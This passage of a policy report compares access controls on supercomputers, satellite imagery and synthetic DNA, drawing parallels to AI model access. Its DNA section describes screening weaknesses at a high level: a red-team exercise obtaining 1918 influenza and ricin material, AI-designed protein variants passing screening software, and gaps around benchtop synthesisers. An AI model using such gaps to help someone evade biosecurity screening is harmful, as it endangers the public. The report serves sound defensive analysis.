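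| Date | Best uncontrollable machine (L) | Could controls still affect uses at 7,000 MTOPS? | At 10,000 MTOPS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS | Yes | Yes |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | About 7,500 | No | Yes |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | No | No |

A threshold of 6,000 MTOPS would have passed the test in mid-1995 but failed it about two years later, so Goodman and colleagues wanted a review at least once a year. They also suspected that most military uses were already possible on computers whose export could not be controlled, or would be by the end of the decade.

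President Clinton announced new rules in October 1995, and they took effect the following January. In countries such as Russia, China, India and Pakistan, civilian buyers could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but military and weapons-related buyers needed a licence starting at 2,000 MTOPS. The 2,000 MTOPS threshold failed the Stanford test from the first day because it was less than half of L. Officials could not give GAO an explanation, or any documents, showing how they had chosen it.

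By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). An ordinary office machine was three to six times as powerful as the computers that a Chinese weapons laboratory had needed an American licence to buy in 1996. The US government had kept raising its limits. It defined a supercomputer as 195 MTOPS in 1992, and by 2002 it required licences for sales to countries such as China only above 190,000 MTOPS, a nearly thousandfold increase in ten years.

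### The auditors' objections

GAO's auditors wrote that the Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues had called computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable without evidence, and had not calculated what controlling them would cost. The study had also described only American military uses, although the government had asked about other countries. Its principal author replied that the government did not collect the necessary data. After the study, officials had relaxed the rules without assessing the threat themselves.

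GAO's auditors found few foreign suppliers. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the market abroad, and Japan, Germany and Britain had export controls similar to the American ones. GAO concluded that countries such as China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The Commerce Department responded that foreign availability was "an outdated Cold War concept", according to testimony in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999).

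The two sides were partly talking about different things. GAO asked whether a buyer could find a foreign seller. Goodman and colleagues also counted American machines that reached buyers through dealers and second-hand sales, which can make a computer hard to control even if every unit is made in the United States.

Goodman and Wolcott returned to the subject in April 1998 with Patrick Homer, in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. GAO mentioned this second study but did not evaluate it. The Bureau of Export Administration released it and announced that the 1995 forecast had proved correct and that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were widely available. The Bureau was defending its own policy, but the desktops of 2004 leave little doubt that the forecast was right about the direction of change. GAO's stronger point was that nobody had established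 what China or India would do with the machines.

### Civilian buyers and weapons laboratories

The 1996 rules made exporters responsible for telling civilian buyers from military ones. The government approved 395 export licences for powerful computers in the 1995 financial year and 42 in 1997. Exporters could easily misjudge a customer in China, where many state-owned companies had ties to the army and sometimes only American intelligence had the relevant information.

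Some computers were soon diverted to weapons and military research sites. Russia reportedly evaded the licensing rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to breaking export law and was fined $8.5 million, the maximum. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the computers to a new commercial centre in the same town. A Chinese military research institute acquired a Sun Microsystems computer through a dealer in Hong Kong and returned it in November 1997.

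These are the cases that American officials discovered. Between January 1996 and September 1997, China bought 77 powerful computers without individual licences, all supposedly for civilians. GAO did not examine how the buyers used them. China had not allowed inspections. Inspections elsewhere usually confirmed only that the computer was at the right address, whereas the gatekeeper in New Delhi had been able to see what people were running.

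The new rules even dropped the supervision requirement for some sales that officials had previously rejected for failing to meet it. A committee had voted against exporting a Cray to a secret Israeli military site because Americans could not enter the building. The government then stopped classifying machines below 7,000 MTOPS as supercomputers. Those machines no longer needed a security plan, so officials could approve the sale, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

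Congress responded in late 1997 by requiring exporters to report every planned sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries of concern. Officials had ten days to object, and the Commerce Department had to inspect each computer after delivery. By January 2002, the department still had about 700 inspections to do, some of computers that were no longer advanced enough to control. President Clinton had recommended repealing these requirements a year earlier, but the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 to keep them in 2003.

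Buyers could also get around a limit on individual machines by linking several together or adding processors after delivery. In 1998 GAO asked the responsible agencies for cases of a country of concern illegally upgrading an American computer, and they supplied none. A House committee concluded the next year that Chinese users were linking weaker machines to get more power. The American government has since controlled advanced computing chips themselves, beginning with an October 2022 rule described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

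### American scientists without supercomputers

Most American academics also lacked supercomputers in the early 1980s, although no law kept them from buying one. In *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering*, Lax (1982) blamed a withdrawal of public money. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, had ended its programme for university computing facilities in 1972, and IBM stopped giving universities generous discounts at about the same time. No American campus had the CDC 7600, the most advanced scientific computer of the early 1970s, though researchers at several foreign universities could use one.

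About 50 supercomputers of the latest generation existed in 1982. Of the 38 in the United States, 25 were in government laboratories, and the nuclear weapons laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos had four Crays each. Only three American universities had recently acquired one. In practice, price and public spending largely determined who had access, and weapons designers had the most.

Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, described the effects in "The Supercomputer Famine in American Universities", a paper for Lax's panel. Astrophysicists who wanted to simulate black holes or exploding stars went to the weapons laboratories, and many became employees there. Others travelled to Munich, where the Max Planck Institute had a Cray reserved for physics and astrophysics. Even scientists employed at the American weapons laboratories could often get more computer time for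 astrophysics in Munich than at home.

Visitors had a few days or months to finish their calculations, and often worked 100 hours a week. They had little time to think about a result before running the next calculation, and sometimes could not examine their output until they had left. Smarr also listed about 60 colleagues at Illinois with possible projects, in fields from severe storms to simulating living cells. He acknowledged that his evidence was largely anecdotal, and he was arguing for a supercomputer on his own campus. But his list is a rare record of work that excluded users wanted to do.

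Lax's panel found that scientists had missed significant research opportunities and that students were not learning to use supercomputers, even though some machines had unused time. The panel recommended connecting researchers to shared machines through a national network, an early form of hosted access. It cited a centre at Livermore that already served fusion researchers elsewhere in this way.

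Opening the machines to more people raised the question of whether foreigners should be allowed to use them. A declassified CIA document records a debate over whether to bar citizens of Soviet-bloc countries from all supercomputers the American government owned and operated. Most agencies wanted a strict ban, but the Department of Energy and the White House science office thought nobody had properly established the need for one.

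In another paper for the Lax report, Bill Buzbee of Los Alamos considered what would happen if a foreign country took the lead in supercomputers. Foreign customers might buy the first two years' production, leaving American technology two years behind, or the foreign government might refuse to sell any. Buzbee called these risks unacceptable and wanted public money for American research. India's government reasoned similarly when it founded C-DAC six years later.

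The United States had the money and the manufacturers to solve its own shortage. The government formed a panel on supercomputers in January 1983, with a working group on access, and the National Science Foundation later opened supercomputer centres for academic researchers. *Building a Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* notes that the Lax report generally gets the credit for these centres. Four decades later, *Retrospective on the Lax Report* (Deelman, Dongarra and colleagues, 2025) found that better networks had broadened access, but that the country still had gaps in training and in maintaining scientific software.

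## Satellite images and rules tied to foreign competition

American officials never agreed on how much foreign supply should matter when they set limits on supercomputers. For satellite pictures of Israel, Congress settled the question with a 1996 law that let American companies sell only pictures no more detailed than those already on the market. In 2020 the Commerce Department applied a similar test to satellite imaging in general.

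### What a sharper image shows

The usual measure of detail is ground sample distance, the width of ground that a single pixel covers. At 2 metres, an ordinary car fills about two pixels. An analyst can find roads, runways and large buildings, but would struggle to tell a car from a van. At 0.4 metres, the same car fills about 50 pixels, and the analyst can count the vehicles in a car park, recognise types of aircraft and see a large hole in a roof.

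From 1960, American intelligence agencies photographed the world from orbit and kept the pictures secret. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 let private companies apply for licences to run imaging satellites and sell the pictures. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. In 1999 an American company, Space Imaging, launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite that could show details about a metre across.

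A satellite operator has more control over its product than a seller of software or computers. It keeps the satellite and decides who gets each picture, much as an AI developer offering hosted access keeps the model and decides who can use it, although customers can still forward the pictures. Delaying the release of pictures can block some uses and leave others mostly intact. A week-old photograph of a warship's position is of little use for attacking the ship, but a journalist can still use an old photograph to prove that a missile destroyed a building.

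### Four ways to withhold an image

The simplest way to restrict satellite images is to write a limit on resolution into the operator's licence. Until 2014, American companies could not sell images sharper than half a metre on the open market, even if their satellites could take them. The government then relaxed the limit to a quarter of a metre.

Shutter control is a licence condition that lets the government order an operator to withhold images of an area on national security grounds. The government has never formally used this power. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) notes that such an order goes to a company, not a newspaper, which largely protects it from a challenge under the constitutional right to a free press. Daniel Bernstein's argument against the encryption rules would be harder to make against shutter control.

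Operators can also limit who may buy their images. Vantor, a large American operator formerly called Maxar, has for years restricted access to images of US bases and other sensitive sites, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery*.

Finally, the government can buy up the supply of images. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon paid Space Imaging for all the available imaging time over the country on its Ikonos satellite, which avoided any legal dispute about shutter control. The purchase worked because, as Columbia Journalism Review points out, no other commercial satellite could photograph Afghanistan in as much detail. A buyer today would have to negotiate with dozens of operators, some of them in countries that would refuse to sell.

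### The limit on pictures of Israel

The 1996 law, known as the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, lets an American agency license satellite images of Israel only if they are "no more detailed or precise" than those available from commercial sources. Congress did not specify a resolution, but from 1998 the limit was 2 metres.

The amendment sets the threshold, which the Stanford supercomputer study calls T, at L, the best product that the government cannot keep from spreading. American companies then lose few sales to foreign rivals, as long as officials keep measuring L. Under a 2006 rule, officials had to look for the resolution that buyers could get "readily and consistently" and in sufficient quantities from non-American sources, so one obscure foreign seller would not be enough to move the limit.

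*Kyl-Bingaman Update* (Brothers, 2020), a presentation to a government advisory committee, described how the Commerce Department's licensing office measured the foreign supply of satellite images. The office found 12 companies in eight foreign countries that operated satellites with a resolution finer than 2 metres and sold the images. Another 13 countries had satellites of that quality for both civilian and military use, and about half of them sold images commercially. More than 20 other satellites or groups of satellites were planned or under construction.

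Officials then contacted 16 operators and resellers to find out whether any would sell them a picture of Israel. Five sold images sharper than 2 metres, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. The office left out suppliers whose own governments limited the resolution they could sell. It obtained 12 sample images and had the resolution of each analysed twice, in case sellers had exaggerated. The sellers' figures were accurate to within 10 centimetres, and the sharpest sample had a ground sample distance of 0.4 metres.

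This was better evidence of foreign availability than officials had for encryption or supercomputers, because it showed what a buyer could get. The test was also narrow enough for a small office to run, and its result determined the new limit.

The Department of Commerce (2020) announced that limit, 0.4 metres, in July 2020. It found very few foreign sources of sharper images, and those did not supply them reliably enough to count. The new limit let American companies show 25 times as many pixels for the same area.

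A jump this large suggests that the old limit had been out of date for some time. The licensing office had last reviewed it in 2018 and left it at 2 metres, although the French Pléiades satellites, launched in 2011 and 2012, were already taking much sharper images. The law set no schedule for reviews, and officials could keep the limit by doing nothing.

Brothers also described a gap in the law. American resellers of satellite images do not need a government licence, so they could sell sharp pictures of Israel from foreign satellites, while American satellite operators could not sell pictures that sharp. The 2026 US review of new AI models has a similar gap because it exempts open models.

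### Tiers that depend on competitors

The Commerce Department rewrote its general licensing rules in May 2020, effective 20 July. Officials now place each satellite system in one of three tiers based on whether anyone else offers substantially the same images. They compare the images before any enhancement, so processing does not put a system in a stricter tier.

| Tier | Who else offers substantially the same images? | What the government can require |
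|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppliers outside US licensing, mainly foreign ones | Basic licence conditions, with no shutter control |
| 2 | Only other US-licensed companies | Basic conditions and shutter control |
| 3 | Nobody | Shutter control and temporary conditions written for that system |

Suppose an American company launches a radar satellite that produces sharper images than any other on the market. The satellite starts in Tier 3, where the government might limit the quality of the images the company can sell. When another American company can match it, the satellite belongs in Tier 2. Once a foreign company can match it too, it belongs in Tier 1, and the government can no longer order the operator to stop taking images of an area.

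The temporary conditions in Tier 3 last one year, and officials can extend them to a total of three years. After that, they expire even if no competitor has caught up. The military has time to adapt, for instance by hiding equipment the new satellites could see, and the company knows when it will be free to sell.

The first of these conditions expired in July 2023, three years after the rules took effect. NOAA removed 39 conditions from the licences of the most capable systems, including some on radar images and on photographing other objects in space.

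This reversed the effect of official inaction. The 2-metre limit on Israel had lasted 22 years partly because changing it required someone to gather evidence. In Tier 3, officials have to act to keep a condition, and they cannot extend it beyond three years.

Officials lifted the satellite restrictions by following a procedure set out in the rules themselves. This was more orderly than the hurried end of the encryption list or the slow loosening of the supercomputer controls.

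The government could also be relaxed because it was the industry's main customer as well as its regulator. It could obtain images through contracts, and it wanted American companies to stay in business and ahead of foreign ones. Relying on government business gave the companies a reason to cooperate that browser makers, with millions of ordinary users, never had. It also gave the government influence that did not depend on the licensing rules, as became clear in 2026.

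### Withheld images of the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed about 175 people. Journalists concluded from satellite images and videos that the missile was probably American, but President Trump denied it. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion as the journalists, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

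Many of the early images of the war came from Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose 200 or more satellites can photograph most of the world's land every day. On 6 March Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf by four days. It soon lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran. On 4 April it indefinitely stopped the general release of these images, including those taken since 9 March (Shakil 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Reuters).

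Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold the images voluntarily. Its message did not name the agency behind the request, and the Pentagon declined to comment. Vantor said that the government had not contacted it and that its own restrictions followed a longstanding policy.

Planet said it would still release images case by case for urgent, "mission-critical" needs or in the public interest. Vantor limited who could order new images, or buy old ones, of areas where American and allied forces were operating or that their adversaries were targeting. Neither company used a list of approved industries like the one for encryption, so an insurer or a newspaper had to ask and could not tell in advance whether it would qualify.

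SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that Planet had restored its images of the Middle East. But Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) reports that a New York Times opinion video in November described restrictions across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. It is unclear whether Planet restored only part of its service in July or imposed new limits later.

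### What foreign suppliers provided

MizarVision, a start-up in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, published images of American forces before and during the war. FlightGlobal reported that the images showed F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base about a day before the attack on Iran began. The company also tracked two American aircraft carriers on their way to the region. It has not disclosed where it gets its images.

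One could still argue for the restriction. Someone in China's private defence industry told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that MizarVision used AI to analyse publicly available Western images. If so, American companies could make its work harder by publishing less. But Planet said it had checked MizarVision's wartime images and found none from its own satellites, and Vantor said it sold nothing to Chinese entities.

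China has more than 640 commercial satellites, according to Chinese state media cited in a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The largest Chinese operator can reportedly photograph any place up to 40 times a day. A distributor in Dubai that works with a Chinese state-owned operator advertised images with "no export license delays", much as Estonian and British firms once advertised encryption free of American rules.

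In September, American officials said Iran had obtained images from Chinese sources of a base in Jordan, taken before and after an Iranian strike there killed three US troops. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases* attributed the account to the Wall Street Journal. i24NEWS's *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 troops* (2026) reported that the officials did not allege direct involvement by the Chinese government. Columbia Journalism Review had found no evidence by May that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. The restriction may have denied Iran some useful images, but the Iranian military evidently still had others.

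Journalists also found substitutes, though poorer ones. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post checked 109 of the pictures Iran had released of damaged American bases against lower-resolution images from Europe's public Copernicus satellites. The newspaper also searched older Planet images. It counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than the American government had acknowledged. One of its reporters told Columbia Journalism Review that recent Planet images would have made the work more precise and removed doubts about whether the Iranian pictures were genuine.

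Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works from public sources, said independent checks were most valuable in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still disputed what had happened. Even the original four-day delay would have missed that period. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought a two-week delay was enough to stop an enemy from using the images for targeting. He suspected that the indefinite hold had more to do with preventing embarrassing revelations about the war. His point about timing is sound for ships and aircraft but weaker for fixed sites, where an attacker could use a two-week-old picture to see what an earlier strike had missed.

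### Requests instead of orders

Under the 2020 rules, restrictions should cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. A voluntary request does not have to meet that standard, and unlike an order, it creates no licence condition that would expire. The government could also ask companies in any tier, including those in Tier 1 that it has no power to order to stop.

Planet was free to refuse, but defence and intelligence work was the fastest-growing part of its business and had expanded by more than 50% the previous year. The House Intelligence Committee has since asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry more tightly, especially companies that regularly supply the government. Kevin O'Connell, who ran the Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce when it issued the 2020 rules, objected that China could easily supply pictures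 of the same places, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

Some foreign governments had already begun seeking images that Washington could not withhold. Vantor noticed more interest in nationally owned systems after the United States temporarily cut Ukraine off from its imagery platform in 2025. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites with 25-centimetre resolution, which have been fully operational since June 2026. Kelevitch doubts that they make the country independent, because it built the satellites with a Finnish company subject to European export controls. By mid-July, European authorities had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a diplomatic request from Washington.

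## Made-to-order DNA and the screening of customers

Companies that make DNA to order sell to almost any laboratory and refuse only certain sequences and buyers. These limits are far looser than those imposed during the war with Iran, when satellite companies withheld images of whole countries from most of their customers.

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, and their order is called its sequence. A customer sends a sequence to a gene synthesis company, which builds the molecule and ships it. Short strands can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), a report from EBRC, an American engineering biology consortium. Most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract research firms.

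The same service could help someone make a dangerous virus. In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York showed that they could produce live poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, and one of them called the work a warning about terrorism. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, cites an estimate by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt that about 30,000 people now have the skills to assemble a pandemic-capable virus. Sceptics have long replied that such work takes hands-on experience that nobody can get from written instructions, and that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces both views through twenty years of argument over what suppliers should check.

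### Checking the order and the buyer

In June 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA, and the supplier delivered it to a house in London. Scientists had advised the reporter on how to make the piece as harmless as possible. The story embarrassed the industry, in which many companies screened orders only sometimes or not at all.

Suppliers that screen orders currently make two checks. They ask for the customer's name, institution and shipping address, and compare the name with government lists of people and organisations they may not supply. They also use software to compare the ordered sequence with databases of regulated pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, question the customer further or reject it.

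The two checks work together. A university laboratory that studies a regulated virus can buy parts of its genetic code after showing a legitimate use for them, but companies should refuse the same order from an unknown buyer. The main exception is smallpox, because companies in the industry's largest consortium have agreed not to make smallpox sequences for anyone.

The American government considered keeping a list of approved customers and decided against it. When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) consulted on its first screening guidance, published in 2010, some respondents asked for such a list. HHS replied that companies would have to share their customer lists and that officials would have to update the combined list too often. It also declined to give refused customers a right of appeal, because companies could already turn down orders for many reasons. Ten years later,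 respondents to another consultation asked for pre-approved customers again, to save money on checks. An AI developer that vets the users of a biology model also has to decide whether to use a list of approved users and whether people it refuses can appeal.

Deciding which sequences are dangerous has been just as difficult. A 2010 National Academies study found that scientists could not predict from a sequence alone whether it would make an organism harmful, so officials relied on lists of organisms already regulated by law. But many of a dangerous organism's genes are harmless by themselves. In 2024, after complaints about a broader draft, the White House limited its screening rules to genes that come from regulated organisms and are known to contribute to disease or toxicity. This should produce fewer false alarms, but it leaves out harmful genes that nobody has identified yet.

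### The cost advantage of not screening

The companies argued about cost before they agreed on a common standard. In 2009 a group of German firms was finishing a code of conduct that required human experts to examine the results of automated searches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automated check that would be faster and cheaper. Critics said it would miss more, and the two companies withdrew it by September. In November they joined three other firms to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose rules still required human review.

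Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) make an estimated 80% of the world's synthetic DNA. The consortium had 23 members in 2022, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Applicants had to show that they could screen orders, but the IGSC did not retest them after they joined.

Members pay for checks that other suppliers can skip, and suppliers that skip them can charge less and don't have to delay sales by questioning customers. Suppose a company spends $90 making an order and $10 screening it. Screening is then a tenth of its costs, but if better machines cut the cost of making the order to $10, screening becomes half. Costs are moving in this direction, because DNA has become much cheaper to make while expert reviewers have not become cheaper to employ. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the American policy institute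 IFP, warned that falling prices would make screening a growing share of suppliers' costs.

Free software has reduced part of the cost of screening. SecureDNA, which began at MIT, is a fully automated system that compares encrypted orders with an encrypted database of dangerous sequences, so customers do not have to reveal their research. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation launched in 2024, offers another free program. DNA providers that use either program still need to establish who their customers are.

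Large companies have screened for more than fifteen years without a general law requiring it, so they can evidently bear the cost, and they also have reputations to protect. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones still did so inconsistently.

Some of these large companies want the government to make screening compulsory. American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking for this in June 2026, alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). American software companies, by contrast, lobbied against the encryption rules in the 1990s. The DNA companies probably differ because they lose few sales by refusing a handful of orders,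 and because a general rule would impose the same costs on their cheaper rivals. Mehta and Hopkins warn that such a rule could also entrench the big companies, which can more easily afford to comply. AEI argues instead that uniform standards would help prevent companies from capturing their regulator.

### Two tests of the system

In October 2023, two MIT graduate students tested DNA suppliers under FBI oversight by placing lightly disguised orders for genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024). Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped DNA, and the pieces together would have been enough to recreate the virus. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reported that the students also obtained the genetic material for the toxin ricin.

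The students' results, made public in 2024, reflected badly on IGSC members as well as their competitors. Esvelt, whose laboratory ran the exercise, wrote in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that even companies that screen orders had sold the material. A supplier could therefore belong to the consortium, screen its orders and still miss what the screening was meant to catch. The exercise did not test whether a buyer could turn the material into a working virus. Its results reflect practices in October 2023, and some companies may have improved theirs since.

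Screening software looks for known harmful proteins, but AI design tools can now produce altered versions of them. In the Microsoft-led study *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, October 2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that thousands of these altered versions had passed through screening software undetected. The researchers then worked with screening providers on a patch. In a second trial, the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

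The 97% figure is encouraging, but it covers only the sequences that the team considered most dangerous. All the proteins were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the undetected ones would have worked. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office, thought it would be harder to anticipate harmful proteins unlike any known today.

The team handled the flaw much as security researchers handle one in ordinary software. Wittmann and Horvitz had written a technical report on it by October 2023, two years before the *Science* article, according to the publication list in Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project*. Suppliers could repair their software before the public heard about the problem, but a patch has no effect at a company that does not screen.

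### A new American policy, without a general law

American rules on screening changed repeatedly between 2023 and 2026. HHS expanded its voluntary guidance in October 2023. The same month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that led to the first binding requirement, a 2024 framework under which federally funded researchers could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. The requirement, which was due to start on 26 April 2025, relied on suppliers to declare their own compliance.

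President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On 5 May he signed another that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the official page on the old rules, carried a notice that new ones were coming. The new rules came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

The new policy replaces suppliers' own declarations with government testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards for screening software, test it and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. HHS will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. In 2010,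 the government decided that a similar list of approved buyers was impractical.

A research institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Washington security organisation NTI, welcomes these penalties but objects that they apply only to recipients of federal research money. A supplier with both public and private customers may decide to screen all of them, but one with only private customers has little reason to do so.

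The rules come fully into force in October 2027, if NIST can keep to the schedule. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of Science's reporting, quotes Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, and Esvelt. Endy supported the move from voluntary to verified screening but pointed out that NIST had a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder but that the 50-nucleotide threshold still left room for evasion.

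Only Congress can extend the requirement to the whole American market. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to regulate gene synthesis. It would require every provider to screen its orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The House has a similar bill. In mid-November, NTI was still urging sponsors to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

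In 2004 Congress passed a narrow law that made it a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, to synthesise smallpox virus without permission. But the law defined the virus so broadly that suppliers feared it might also cover the harmless relative used in smallpox vaccine. This helps explain why the industry's first consortium wanted to influence regulation before an accident or attack led to worse rules.

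Other governments have chosen different ways to make companies screen, or have left the decision to them:

| Measure | Who would have to screen | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Issued; full force in October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | All gene synthesis providers | Not passed |
| UK guidance | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |
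| EU Biotech Act | Every business making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Private as well as public suppliers | Stalled over its rules on genetic modification |

The EU proposal is the strictest of these. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. Britain asks for checks similar to those in the American guidance and tells suppliers to have customers update their details every 18 months, but it has no comparable way to enforce this.

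### Machines in the buyer's laboratory

A company that ships DNA can judge each order. A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so the company that sold the machine may have no control over what the buyer makes. The difference resembles the one between hosting an AI model and handing over its weights.

The American guidance of 2023 called on manufacturers of these machines to vet buyers, track how the machines were used, build in sequence screening and log activity. Commenters on the draft had already pointed out that a manufacturer would have to keep track of each machine for its whole working life. The 2024 framework went further by calling for machines that checked every sequence against an updated database before making it, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's guide to the rules. But officials had not settled how to verify that manufacturers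 complied.

Under the November 2026 policy, a new machine must refuse any job that a NIST-verified screener has not authorised. It may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has checked. The buyer owns the machine but needs outside permission to use it, which restores some of the control that a supplier has over postal orders. Security therefore depends on whether an owner can disable the lock.

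Machines already in laboratories are a larger gap. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, told Science that many of them remain open to misuse because the policy covers only new equipment. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but does not require them to. Similarly, a rule that covers only new AI models would not affect copies of already published models that people have.

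*Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, listed benchtop machines and differences between national rules among the hardest problems for the new policy. ARI wanted Congress to let officials update screening standards without a new law each time. That would help because faster machines and better protein design can make a fixed technical threshold obsolete, much as desktop computers overtook the limits on supercomputers.

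### How much of the market the rules reach

Screening has allowed a potentially dangerous technology to remain in wide use. A vaccine laboratory can order ordinary genes and have them in a week, and if it has a good reason, it can also buy sequences that the supplier would refuse to sell to a stranger. Because suppliers refuse only a narrow set of orders, most customers have little reason to campaign against the system or finance an alternative supplier. But screening protects against the few dangerous buyers only if nearly all suppliers do it, because one careless supplier can make the sale that the others turned down.

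The new American policy directly covers a minority of the world market for synthetic DNA. The legal review *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that federally funded organisations make up roughly three quarters of American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States accounts for 30% to 40% of world purchases. If federally funded customers spend in proportion to their numbers, the policy covers 23% to 30% of world purchases.

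Its indirect reach should be larger, because foreign suppliers that want to sell to American universities will have to comply, and many may find it simpler to screen all their customers. Mehta and Hopkins think that requirements for the entire American market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. China has no national screening policy, but its large suppliers BGI and Tsingke have joined the IGSC and say they follow its rules.

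Buyers not covered by the American policy could still matter a good deal. An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Laboratories doing this research are more likely than most to have the relevant skills, though nearly all presumably have legitimate reasons for their work.

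Even the people trying to close these gaps do not expect complete coverage soon. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, for 2030. They want more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the companies that screen, meeting both targets at their minimum would leave 28% of companies that either do not screen or fail the test:

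1 − (0.80 × 0.90) = 0.28

Sentinel Bio therefore also wants companies and governments to limit what they disclose, so that an attacker cannot tell which suppliers are careless. A refused order then carries some risk for the buyer, particularly if the supplier reports it. But this secrecy makes it harder for honest customers and outside researchers to judge how well the system works, and the MIT exercise showed how much a voluntary system could miss until somebody tested it.

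Gronvall supports screening but considers it one measure among many, because scientists can alter organisms without ordering DNA made from scratch. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a pandemic that began naturally.

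## Claude Mythos Preview and access lists run by AI companies

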